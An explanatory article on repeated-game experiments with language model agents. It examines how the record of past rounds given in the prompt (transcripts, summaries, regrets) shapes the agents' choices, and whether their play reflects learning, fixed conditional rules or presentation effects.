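# Whether language model agents learn from past rounds in repeated games, and how the record shown in the prompt shapes their choices

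## Repeated games and how a language model remembers past rounds

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A language model agent combines such a model with a second program that turns its output into moves, purchases or messages. Since about 2023, researchers have had these agents play the small games that economists use to study cooperation and competition among people. The game is often a repeated game, in which players face the same choice and the same payoffs over many rounds. Players can learn from earlier rounds. For instance, an opponent who alternates between two options is easy to anticipate after a few rounds. It is hard to establish whether language model agents learn from earlier rounds, partly because an agent's only memory of them is the text the experimenter gives it.

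### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

Much of this research uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting, and each receives points according to both choices. The row player's points come first in each cell:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

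If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns the row player more points either way, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for the column player. If both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect, is a social dilemma.

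Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the game when the players meet once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When both players defect, one who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium because a player who switches to defection while the other cooperates rises from 3 points to 5.

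Repetition changes this, because a strategy can now contain a threat. Consider the plan "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever". Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that the game goes on for another. If both players follow the plan, each can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

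3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, and at δ = ½ the expected number of later rounds is one, so the two balance. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same calculation with a discount on future payoffs in place of a chance of stopping. With a discount factor of 0.4, defecting earns 5.67 and cooperating earns 5. With a factor of 0.6, cooperating earns 7.5 and defecting earns 6.5. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is a milder threat, so it sustains cooperation with these payoffs only when δ is at least two thirds.

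Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium at any δ, so sensible players need not cooperate even when δ is above one half. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that if the players are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 point each can come from some equilibrium. Competent players could therefore cooperate 90% of the time or 5% of the time, so we can't tell from the cooperation rate alone whether an agent has learned anything.

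When players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. The round before it then has no future cooperation to protect either, and the same argument applies back to round 1. Many experiments announce the number of rounds, which makes constant defection the equilibrium, but models don't necessarily play that way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a ten-round social dilemma where four players pay into a common pot. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not cut their contributions in a round that the prompt named as the last. Teo interprets this as the models retrieving an association with the type of game rather than reasoning backwards from its end. Unlike people's contributions, the models'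 contributions also did not decline over the rounds.

### One round of an experiment

Documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI indicates that their models do not retain a conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs reach its models as stateless, so the caller sends the whole conversation every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still works from the earlier text as input, and OpenAI charges for it as input.

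So the experimenter writes a program that runs the game. Before round 4 the program assembles a prompt out of the rules, a question, and the record, meaning the text that reports earlier rounds to the agent. An invented example:

> You and another player are in a game with several rounds. In every round each of you picks A or B without seeing the other's pick.  
> If both pick A, each gets 3 points. If both pick B, each gets 1. If the picks differ, whoever picked B gets 5 and whoever picked A gets 0.  
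> After every round there is an 80% chance of another. Collect as many points as you can.  
> Round 1: you picked A, the other player picked A. You got 3, they got 3.  
> Round 2: you picked A, the other player picked B. You got 0, they got 5.  
> Round 3: you picked B, the other player picked B. You got 1, they got 1.  
> It is now round 4. Reply with one letter.

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with A for cooperate and B for defect. The record shows three past rounds, a number called the history length. The program sends the text to the model and receives a letter. It gets the other player's move from a fixed script, or from a second model whose prompt has the roles reversed. Then it looks up the points, adds a line for round 4 to the record, and sends the longer text as the prompt for round 5.

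Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, ran this loop for ten rounds at a time with OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They labelled the options F and J to keep loaded words like "defect" out of the prompt. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, ran it for 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with models from late 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each round was a separate query containing the rules and a record of every earlier round. The record listed choices and outcomes but not the model's reasoning, so in round 41 the model could use what it had worked out about its opponent in round 40 only if it worked it out again from the moves.

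Small choices in how the program runs the game can also affect the results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which uses the payoffs in the table above, an answer that the program still cannot read after one retry counts as a defection. Each round's prompt also contains the rounds before it, so the rounds of one game are not independent observations. The independent unit is the run, one complete game from first round to last, so thirty runs of ten rounds give thirty independent observations, not three hundred.

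The record of past rounds in the prompt does not have to be true. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier turns in a conversation need not have come from the model. An experimenter can shorten, reorder, reword or invent the record before asking for the next move. This can't be done to human players, because they remember what happened.

### What learning can mean for a fixed function

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and these don't change during a game. In-context learning is the model's ability to do a task better because of examples or evidence in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) credits its first systematic demonstration to GPT-3. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes it as y ~ p(y | P, x; θ), meaning that the model draws its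 answer y from a distribution that depends on the prompt material P, the new question x and the weights θ. In a repeated game, the record of past rounds is part of P.

The agent is therefore a fixed function from text to probabilities over actions. If it cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 9, either the text or the random draw was different. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses the standard game theory definition of a strategy, which is a function from histories of play to probabilities over actions. A language model instead takes a text about the history, so two texts that report the same history can lead to different probabilities.

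A language model is a function that never changes, so it can "learn" only in the sense of using evidence well. Strategic learning here means using evidence from past rounds to better estimate how others play, and making better choices because of that estimate. Kang similarly separates updating beliefs about opponents from coming to respond nearly optimally to those beliefs. The paper's theorem is that agents with both abilities eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game under certain conditions, including that their initial beliefs don't rule out the truth.

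Strategic learning requires a model to predict the other player's moves and adjust its own play accordingly, and a model can do the first without the second. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which both players want to match but prefer different options, against a partner who alternated between the two. When they also asked GPT-4 for a forecast, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards but kept choosing its own preferred option. It began to alternate from round 6 when they had it predict before choosing.

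A rising score isn't enough either, since scores also rise when an opponent becomes more generous. Regret, the payoff of the best available action minus the payoff received, is a better measure, but the choice of game matters too. If the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates 70% of the time whatever anyone does, the best reply is to defect, as it would be at 20% or 95%. A perfect learner would therefore behave exactly like an agent that ignores the record and always defects. The useful thing to learn in this game is how the opponent *reacts*. An agent that forecasts only the next move and picks the best reply to it will defect every time, however good the forecast, because the benefit of cooperating comes in later rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the best move depends entirely on what the opponent is about to play, so the game is a clearer test of learning.

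### Three rival explanations

If the agent answers B after reading the invented record, it may have concluded that the other player has settled on B. It may be copying the other player's last move, or extending a text in which the latest letters are all B. Or it may favour B because of the prompt's wording, and would have picked B against any player. We can't distinguish these explanations from one answer, and often can't from a whole run.

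A *conditional strategy*, such as tit-for-tat, is a fixed rule that sets the next move based on what happened in recent rounds. Such a rule responds to the opponent and may earn a high score without estimating anything. A learner is also a fixed function, but older rounds can affect its choice. If two records end the same way but the opponent behaved differently earlier on, a rule that looks only at recent rounds makes the same move in both cases, while a learner may choose differently. Simple rules of this kind can account for a lot of behaviour. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns (2025)*, where agents made 100 choices in each of several tasks, the language models' choices matched those of a player driven by recent outcomes 78% to 91% of the time. In most tasks, the rate at which they picked the better option hardly changed.

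One would expect a program originally trained to predict text to continue patterns, so that after a record full of B it chooses B again, whatever B has earned. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024. The task had ten buttons with different average rewards and no opponent. The researchers wrote artificial histories in which one button recurred up to 100 times, then recorded the model's next choice. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time regardless of reward. The 27-billion model did so only 14% of the time, so size evidently helps, but it stuck with the best button it had seen and left others untried. The experiment doesn't show how far these results apply to current models or to games with an opponent.

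A *presentation effect* is a change in behaviour caused by how the same facts are worded, ordered or laid out. The continuation probability supplies a striking case. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap (2026)*, GPT-4.1 never cooperated in the first round under a plain prompt, at any of the continuation probabilities tested. Rewording the sentence that stated the probability, and moving it, took first-round cooperation from 0 of 40 to 37 of 40. (The change of wording and the change of place came together, so nobody can say which of them did it.)

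The way a prompt is presented could change play over rounds even when its wording stays the same. One way this could happen is that the wording influences an opening move, the move enters the record, and the partner reacts to it. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic instructions either as a sentence or two of prose or as a bulleted list. Against scripted opponents, switching formats changed cooperation by 27 percentage points on average. When two copies of the model played each other, cooperation fell by 75 points, from 98.2% with prose to 23.0% with bullets. The layout of the record had a much smaller effect in that study, at most 6.2 points for the same model.

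### Telling them apart

The experimenter writes the record, so they can test the rival explanations by changing it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three interventions. "Shuffled" means that the experimenter reorders and renumbers the past rounds but leaves the moves and points within each round unchanged.

| Explanation | The opponent changes its way of playing | The record is shuffled | The record is reworded |
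|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic learning | Play shifts towards the best reply to the new behaviour, once enough rounds show it | No change if the opponent's moves are independent draws at fixed odds; worse play if the order held the evidence | No change |
| Conditional strategy | Play shifts as soon as the new moves reach the rounds that the rule covers, whether or not the shift pays | The next move depends on whichever rounds now stand last | No change |
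| Continuation of a pattern | The old habit persists until the text holds enough of a new one | Change if the agent was extending a sequence; none if it repeats the commonest move | Change if the new wording breaks up the repetition |
| Presentation effect | No change tied to the opponent's switch | Possible change, unrelated to what the rounds reveal about the opponent | Change |

How shuffling the record of past rounds should affect a learner depends on the opponent. If the opponent chooses moves with fixed probabilities, the order of the rounds carries no information and a good learner should ignore it. But tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move, so nearly all the evidence of its strategy is in the order. Shuffling the record destroys that evidence, and a learner should then do worse.

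An agent can adapt to a change in its opponent's strategy without having learned what that strategy is. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models (2025)*, opponents switched strategy partway through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models adapted with "moderate speed", and the best of them adapted faster than ten human participants did. But tit-for-tat also adapts, within a single round, and it only copies the opponent's last move. How an agent's play changes is more informative than how quickly it changes. Suppose an opponent switches from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation. An agent trying to maximize its points should now defect, while an agent playing tit-for-tat will keep cooperating. However, as long as the agent cooperates, both of the opponent's strategies produce the same record, so the agent has to risk a defection to detect the switch.

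## What the record of past rounds contains

The invented record in the last section listed both players' picks and points, one line per round. An experimenter could instead list only the agent's own picks, replace the points with a figure for how much better the agent could have done, or include every reply the agent wrote. Most experiments use only one format, so they can't show how much the format matters. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) ran the same games with eight formats. In one game, the average number of agents making the equilibrium choice ranged from under 5 to nearly all 18, depending on the format.

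### The choices an experimenter makes

The record can list only the agent's own actions or every player's. In two-player games, an agent can often infer the other player's action from its own action and points. For example, an agent that cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and got 0 points knows that the other player defected. In larger groups, the agent's own action and points may not be enough to tell who did what.

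The record can report payoffs or regret. Calculating an agent's regret for a single round means comparing its action with the alternatives while holding everyone else's actions fixed. If the record includes regret, the experimenter has already made this comparison for the agent. Because the others' actions are fixed, single-round regret also ignores how they will react later. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the last section, cooperating always carries a regret of 1 or 2 points and defecting carries none. A record of regrets would therefore favour defection in every round, even when the threat of retaliation makes cooperation the better choice.

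The record can be a full transcript or a summary. In a transcript, the agent receives the rules, each round's result as a new message, and its own reply to each message. In a summary, it receives one message with the rules and a list of results. Some summaries also include statistics that the agent would otherwise have to calculate. For example, one of the layouts Ye and colleagues used adds each player's cooperation rate and average payoff to the list of moves.

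Summarising can lose information, and *EVOLvE* (2024) gives a formal test for whether it does. Let R(T) be the lowest total regret that any agent could reach over T rounds with the raw record, and S(T) the lowest with the rewritten one. The rewriting preserves what matters if

S(T)/T − R(T)/T → 0 as T grows.

A tally of the opponent's moves passes this test if the opponent picks moves at random with fixed probabilities, but may fail if the evidence is in the order of the moves. The test concerns the best possible agent, though, and an actual model may do better with less information. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found that the models of that time explored their options properly only when given a pre-processed history, although the raw history contained all the information.

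Finally, the record can include the agent's own earlier reasoning. Wang and colleagues left it out of their rock-paper-scissors experiment. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, included it in a game where GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Each agent saw its own earlier actions, messages and private explanations. It wasn't shown the other player's actions but could infer them, because the game continued only if nobody had attacked. In the basic two-player version, the earlier reasoning had little chance to affect choices, because 65% of games ended in an attack and nearly all of those attacks came in the first period, when the record was empty.

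Studies also differ in how many rounds they show. *The Memory Curse* (2026) shows its agents only the most recent rounds, while Goodyear and colleagues always showed every past round.

### Eighteen drivers and two road networks

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o (August 2024 version) act as drivers travelling from the same start to the same destination. In each of 40 rounds, the drivers chose their routes simultaneously, and each received 400 points minus the cost of the trip. The design follows a laboratory experiment with human players, *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009).

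The simpler network has two roads. Each road has one stretch with a fixed cost of 210 points and another that costs each driver 10 points for every driver on it, so with n drivers on a road, each driver's cost is 210 + 10n. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each road and each driver's cost is 300. A driver who switched would be the tenth on the other road and have a cost of 310.

If 17 of the 18 drivers take the same road, each of them loses 210 + 170 = 380 points and keeps 20. If one of them had switched, that driver would have shared the other road with one driver, lost 210 + 20 = 230 points and kept 170. Each of the 17 therefore has a regret of 170 − 20 = 150 points. In general, a driver on a road with n drivers has a regret of 10(2n − 19) when n is 10 or more, and no regret when n is 9 or less.

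The other network adds a free bridge between the two roads. A driver who crosses it uses both stretches whose cost depends on traffic and avoids both fixed-cost ones. This route is dominant, or best whatever the others do, because switching to it from either old road replaces a fixed cost of 210 with a stretch that costs at most 180, even with all 18 drivers on it. In equilibrium everybody therefore crosses the bridge and has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360, which is 60 more than without the bridge. This is Braess's paradox, and it makes the network a social dilemma.

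The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the bridge, averaged over rounds and runs:

| Facts in the record | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own choices only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

An average of 14.82 human players took the bridge, compared with 18 at equilibrium. When agents saw a summary instead of a transcript, 6 to 8 more of them took the bridge, except when the record gave regret and only the agent's own choices. In that case, nearly all the agents shown a transcript already took it. Replacing payoffs with regret and leaving out the others' choices also raised the number on the bridge in every comparison. The agents closer to equilibrium generally earned less, as Braess's paradox implies.

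The best route in this network doesn't depend on the other drivers, and every prompt contains the cost rules, so an agent could calculate the best route before the first round. Better play with some records may therefore not mean that the agents learned better from them. In two of the runs with transcripts of regrets and the agents' own choices, the distance from equilibrium stayed the same for all 40 rounds, so those runs show no learning over time, however good the play was.

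### Regret, equilibrium and human behaviour

Showing agents their regrets makes the bridge network much easier. Crossing the bridge always gives a regret of 0, and the other two routes always give at least 30, so an agent only has to repeat whatever gave 0, without estimating what the others will do. Goodyear and colleagues looked at the last-round reasoning of one agent for each kind of record. The one with a summary of regrets noted that it had never had any regret on the bridge, and stayed there.

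Payoffs are harder to use because an agent's points from the bridge fall as more drivers join it, and the record doesn't show how many points the other routes would have earned. One agent shown a summary of payoffs reasoned that everyone might crowd onto the bridge and considered a quieter route, which would have earned it fewer points. For agents shown regret, the experimenter had already compared the routes, so the high numbers in the regret rows are weak evidence that GPT-4o can compare them itself.

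GPT-4o agents came closest to human play with a different record from the one that brought them closest to equilibrium. The human average was 14.82 over all 40 rounds, during which people moved gradually to the bridge. GPT-4o agents came nearest to that average, at 15.90, when the record summarized the agent's own choices and payoffs. Two standard learning algorithms that Goodyear and colleagues simulated were slightly nearer, at 13.81 and 13.87.

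Even the 15.90 isn't a like-for-like comparison. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, note that players in the earlier experiment saw the whole group's choices and costs after each round. GPT-4o agents shown payoffs and everyone's choices averaged 10.88 when the record was a summary and 4.74 when it was a transcript. So GPT-4o resembled people most when it had less information than they did. A researcher who wants agents to stand in for people could pick the record that reproduces the human result, but that record might not do so in another game.

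### Why the agents swing between roads

In the two-road network, agents shown transcripts of payoffs and everyone's choices moved back and forth between the roads in a crowd. These swings cancelled out across rounds, so the roads averaged 9.03 and 8.97 drivers, which looks like a near-perfect equilibrium. In an average round, though, the emptier road held only about 15% of the drivers, or fewer than three. With summaries, it held about 40%, or seven.

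Suppose 13 drivers took the lower road and 5 took the upper one. Each of the 13 paid 340, and would have paid 270 by switching alone. If all 13 reason this way and switch, all 18 drivers end up on the upper road, and each has a reason to leave it. An example prompt in the paper shows 13, then 1, then 14 drivers on the lower road in the first three rounds.

Each switch is the best reply to the previous round, but it fails because many copies of one model make it at the same time. If the drivers moved one at a time, they would settle at nine on each road. Predicting the switch doesn't solve the problem either, because if every agent expects the others to leave and stays put, the crowded road stays crowded. The agents also didn't always act on such predictions. One agent with a transcript predicted that many drivers would leave the crowded road for the other one, and then joined them.

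Human groups avoid this partly because their members differ. Gisches and Rapoport describe earlier research that found two types of driver. "Myopic" drivers move to whichever road was better last time, and "contrarians" stay because they expect the myopic drivers to leave. In one of Gisches and Rapoport's own sessions, one student kept to a single route through all 60 rounds of each network, while four others switched in almost every round. The group still came close to equilibrium.

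Agents can play steadily and still divide unevenly between the roads. Summaries of regrets and the agent's own choices did best in the bridge network, but here they gave the most uneven split, with averages of 7.86 and 10.14 drivers per road. The agent whose reasoning the researchers examined stayed on the busier road because its regrets there had been low. With ten drivers on a road, the regret is only 10 points, so an agent that accepts low regret has little reason to move.

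The swings also occur with a model other than GPT-4o. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a similar game with 50 agents based on the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent's record showed which road it had taken and how long the trip took on each of the previous five days. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road after two rounds. All 29 then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. Across the runs, an average of 99% of agents changed roads each round, and the average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 60 minutes when agents are split evenly between the roads.

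When Ezaki and colleagues added both roads' travel times from the day before, the share of agents changing roads fell to 66% and the average trip to 71 minutes. Goodyear and colleagues found the opposite, as their agents switched less when the record left out the others' choices. The studies differ in model, group size and prompt, and it's hard to say which of these explains the conflicting results. Still, showing an agent only its own past doesn't reliably produce steady play.

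It is also odd that the extra numbers had any effect, because they added no information about the previous day. With two roads and a known number of drivers, an agent can calculate the traffic on both roads from its own travel time. The agents evidently responded to having the numbers written out. The GPT agents were also not learning in the simple way that simulated learners did, by favouring roads with lower estimated travel times. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is everyone on one road, the report lowered the GPT agents' imbalance from 0.48 to 0.23 but raised the simulated learners' imbalance from 0.06 to 0.44.

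Gisches and Rapoport ran the same comparison with people, in networks with four and six routes, where players can't work out everyone's choices from their own costs. Five groups of 18 students saw what everyone had done, and five groups saw only the traffic and costs on their own route. Average route choices differed significantly in only one of ten comparisons, although the groups with less information approached equilibrium more slowly in the six-route network. In the bridge network, 3.5 to 7.6 more GPT-4o agents took the bridge in three of the four comparisons when the record left out the others' choices. People's average choices depended much less on whether they saw what others had chosen.

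### The agent's own earlier answers

Goodyear and colleagues regard the advantage of summaries over transcripts as their clearest result. Their summary lists the result of every round, so it gives the same facts about the game as a transcript. It leaves out the agent's own replies, which are long because every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. By round 40, a transcript contains 39 of them. The two records therefore differ in layout, length and whether they include earlier replies. The researchers noticed that agents with transcripts often considered only the latest round, but any of these three differences could be the cause.

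Experiments outside games separate these factors better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier answers with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The 2,973 conversations came from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

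That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Without the models' earlier answers, scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier code was presumably useful. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models, including GPT-4o, did better. GPT-4o's improvement fits the idea that its own replies hurt it in the road game, but none of these tasks was a game.

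Length doesn't seem to explain the effect. Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until the filler had as many words as the answer it replaced. On the 264 conversations in this comparison, the short filler raised scores by 0.069 and the long filler by 0.068.

They then replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of the conversations, but this figure overstates the benefit because, with about six attempts per conversation, some would succeed by chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A fairer test compares a replacement with a replay that keeps the earlier answer. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, an open model,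 replacements beat these replays by 0.085 on average.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in everyday conversations. About 14% of GPT-5.2's replies carried over a mistake or an unwanted habit from an earlier answer, according to another model that checked them. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all of them. This is to be expected, since a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its prompt, but it shows that length alone wasn't the cause. The researchers also found that one-sentence summaries of earlier answers often worked as well as the full answers or better.

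Summarizing older rounds may help mainly by removing the originals from the prompt. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on eight tasks, including mazes and strategic games. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with the whole conversation in its prompt, 68.8 when the program periodically replaced older rounds with a summary, and 68.9 when the program deleted them without a summary. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 64.6, 67.5 and 71.1 under the same three conditions. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to models imitating their own earlier responses. But deleting old rounds also removes their results, so this experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from imitation.

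Imitation could explain why the transcript did almost no harm in the last row of the road table. If an agent's earlier replies nearly all chose the bridge, copying them gives the right answer. Keeping the transcript but cutting each past reply down to the name of the chosen route would test this directly.

Removing the conversation hurts performance when the agent needs it to work out how an opponent plays. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests GPT-5.5 and other models, agents run experiments to reconstruct the program another player follows. Clearing the conversation after each round consistently made the reconstructions worse, even though the agents kept their own notes from round to round. The notes evidently left out evidence that the conversation had contained.

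## Fixed rules that react to a partner's last move

An agent can respond sensibly to its partner for a whole game while using only the last line of the record. A memory-one strategy is a conditional strategy that depends on the previous round and on nothing earlier. Two players with two options produce four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe it:

(p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD)

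The first letter of each subscript is the agent's own last move and the second is its partner's, with C for cooperate and D for defect, so p_CD is the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected. A fifth number gives the probability of cooperating in round 1, when there is no record, and it equals 1 for all four rules in this table. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules' names, which come from the literature on the evolution of cooperation.

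| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanent retaliation (GRIM) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Permanent retaliation requires the agent to remember only the last round, even though the partner's defection may have happened ninety rounds ago. Once the agent has defected, its own last move is D, so the last outcome can't be CC, and under the rule it defects again.

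Suppose now that a partner cooperates in all ten rounds of a game except for one accidental defection in round 4. With the payoffs from the first section's table, the two best-known rules do this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | 29 |
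| Permanent retaliation | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | 39 |

The two rules make the same moves through round 5, when both answer the accident with a defection, and first differ in round 6. Because the players never both defect in the same round here, Forgiver makes the same moves as tit-for-tat throughout, and win-stay, lose-shift makes the same moves as permanent retaliation.

Each rule's score depends on the partner. If the partner plays tit-for-tat and defects once by mistake in round 4, permanent retaliation earns 19 points, because both players defect from round 6 onwards. Tit-for-tat earns 24, because the players take turns defecting.

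### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

Akata and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, using models from 2023 or earlier. They had GPT-4, two GPT-3.5-era models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play one another in 144 two-player games with two options each, for ten rounds at a time and 1,224 games in all. GPT-4 did best, earning 85% of its maximum possible points. That maximum assumes that both players choose whatever suits the model being scored, so the percentage doesn't measure how well GPT-4 responded to its actual partner.

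In the more informative runs, GPT-4 played a Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Each player scored 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 10 and the cooperator 0. GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner who always cooperated. It cooperated once and then defected nine times against both a constant defector and a partner who defected only in round 1. Permanent retaliation, (1, 0, 0, 0), reproduces all three runs.

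Akata and colleagues rightly call this behaviour unforgiving, but it isn't clearly a failure to learn. The partner kept cooperating through nine defections in a row. Each round added evidence that this partner didn't retaliate, and defecting against such a partner earns 10 points instead of 8. A learner interested only in points would have made the same nine moves. The run against the constant cooperator is harder to explain as learning, because GPT-4 never defected there, not even in the announced last round, when it would have gained 2 points at no risk.

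GPT-4 could find the best reply when the prompt described the partner in words. Told that the other player would defect once and cooperate otherwise, it defected in all ten rounds, which is worth 95 points, compared with the 90 it earned without being told. When the prompt instead mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. Changing the option labels or the currency mostly left the retaliation in place, except in two variants that paid in coins. GPT-4 could therefore drop its fixed rule after reading one sentence about the partner, though it did not do so after the partner cooperated for nine rounds.

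### Taking turns

The same study's other main game is the Battle of the Sexes, the matching game in which GPT-4 predicted its partner's alternation but didn't follow it. A player gets 10 points for a match on their preferred option, 7 for a match on the other option, and none for a mismatch. The partner started with the option GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 stuck to that option, so it matched in five of the ten rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the partner's alternation.

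GPT-4 predicted the alternation from round 3, two rounds sooner, when the researchers presented the same moves to it as a game between two strangers. When it had to make a prediction before choosing, it began alternating in round 5 in the published version (round 6 in the preprint).

GPT-4 took until round 5 to start matching its alternating partner. This is the best candidate for learning in the experiment, but a memory-one rule could have done better. An agent that always picks the option its partner did *not* pick last time matches such a partner in every round from round 2. GPT-4 evidently wasn't following that rule, and its delay suggests that it needed several rounds of evidence. However, a program that merely continues a sequence of alternating letters would also need a few letters before the sequence was clear.

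Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored 0.74 points more on average when they played against the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their scores hardly differed between versions.

### A hundred rounds against random opponents

Ten rounds may be too few for a model to work out how its opponent plays. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used games of 100 rounds to test Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded. In each game, the opponent cooperated with a fixed probability α. The study varied α from 0 to 1 and repeated each setting 100 times.

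They also tested whether the models could read the record, which most earlier studies had assumed. In three separate games, they asked comprehension questions after every round. Some were about the rules, such as the lowest payoff possible in a round. Others were about particular rounds ("Which action did player A play in round 5?") or totals, such as how often a player had defected. The models mostly answered between 80% and 100% of each type correctly. Llama 2 had trouble with the totals until the researchers wrote running totals into the prompt, after which it was nearly perfect.

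A model that can report how often its opponent has defected has all the evidence it needs about an opponent of this kind, but its answers can't show whether it uses that evidence when it chooses a move. Llama 2 at first responded sensibly to a constant defector, defecting from about the tenth round at the latest. With the full record in its prompt, it then gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated in every round even though its opponent never had. Fontana and colleagues therefore showed only the last ten rounds in their main experiment. *The Memory Curse* reports the reverse for newer models, which cooperate less when the record is longer.

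In that experiment, Llama 3 seemed to be a sharp judge of opponents. It cooperated in nearly every round with an opponent that always cooperated, and in fewer than 30% of rounds with any opponent that did not, even one that nearly always did. But permanent retaliation produces the same curve. An agent following that rule is still cooperating in round n only if the opponent has cooperated in all n − 1 earlier rounds, which has probability αⁿ⁻¹. Averaged over 100 rounds, its cooperation rate is

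(1 − α¹⁰⁰) / (100(1 − α)).

At α = 0.9 this comes to 10%, and at α = 1 nothing triggers the agent to defect, so it cooperates 100% of the time. The apparent judgement only reflects the chance that a hundred rounds pass without a defection. Fontana and colleagues compared the models' moves with a list of standard strategies and found that permanent retaliation was the best match for Llama 3 at every level of hostility.

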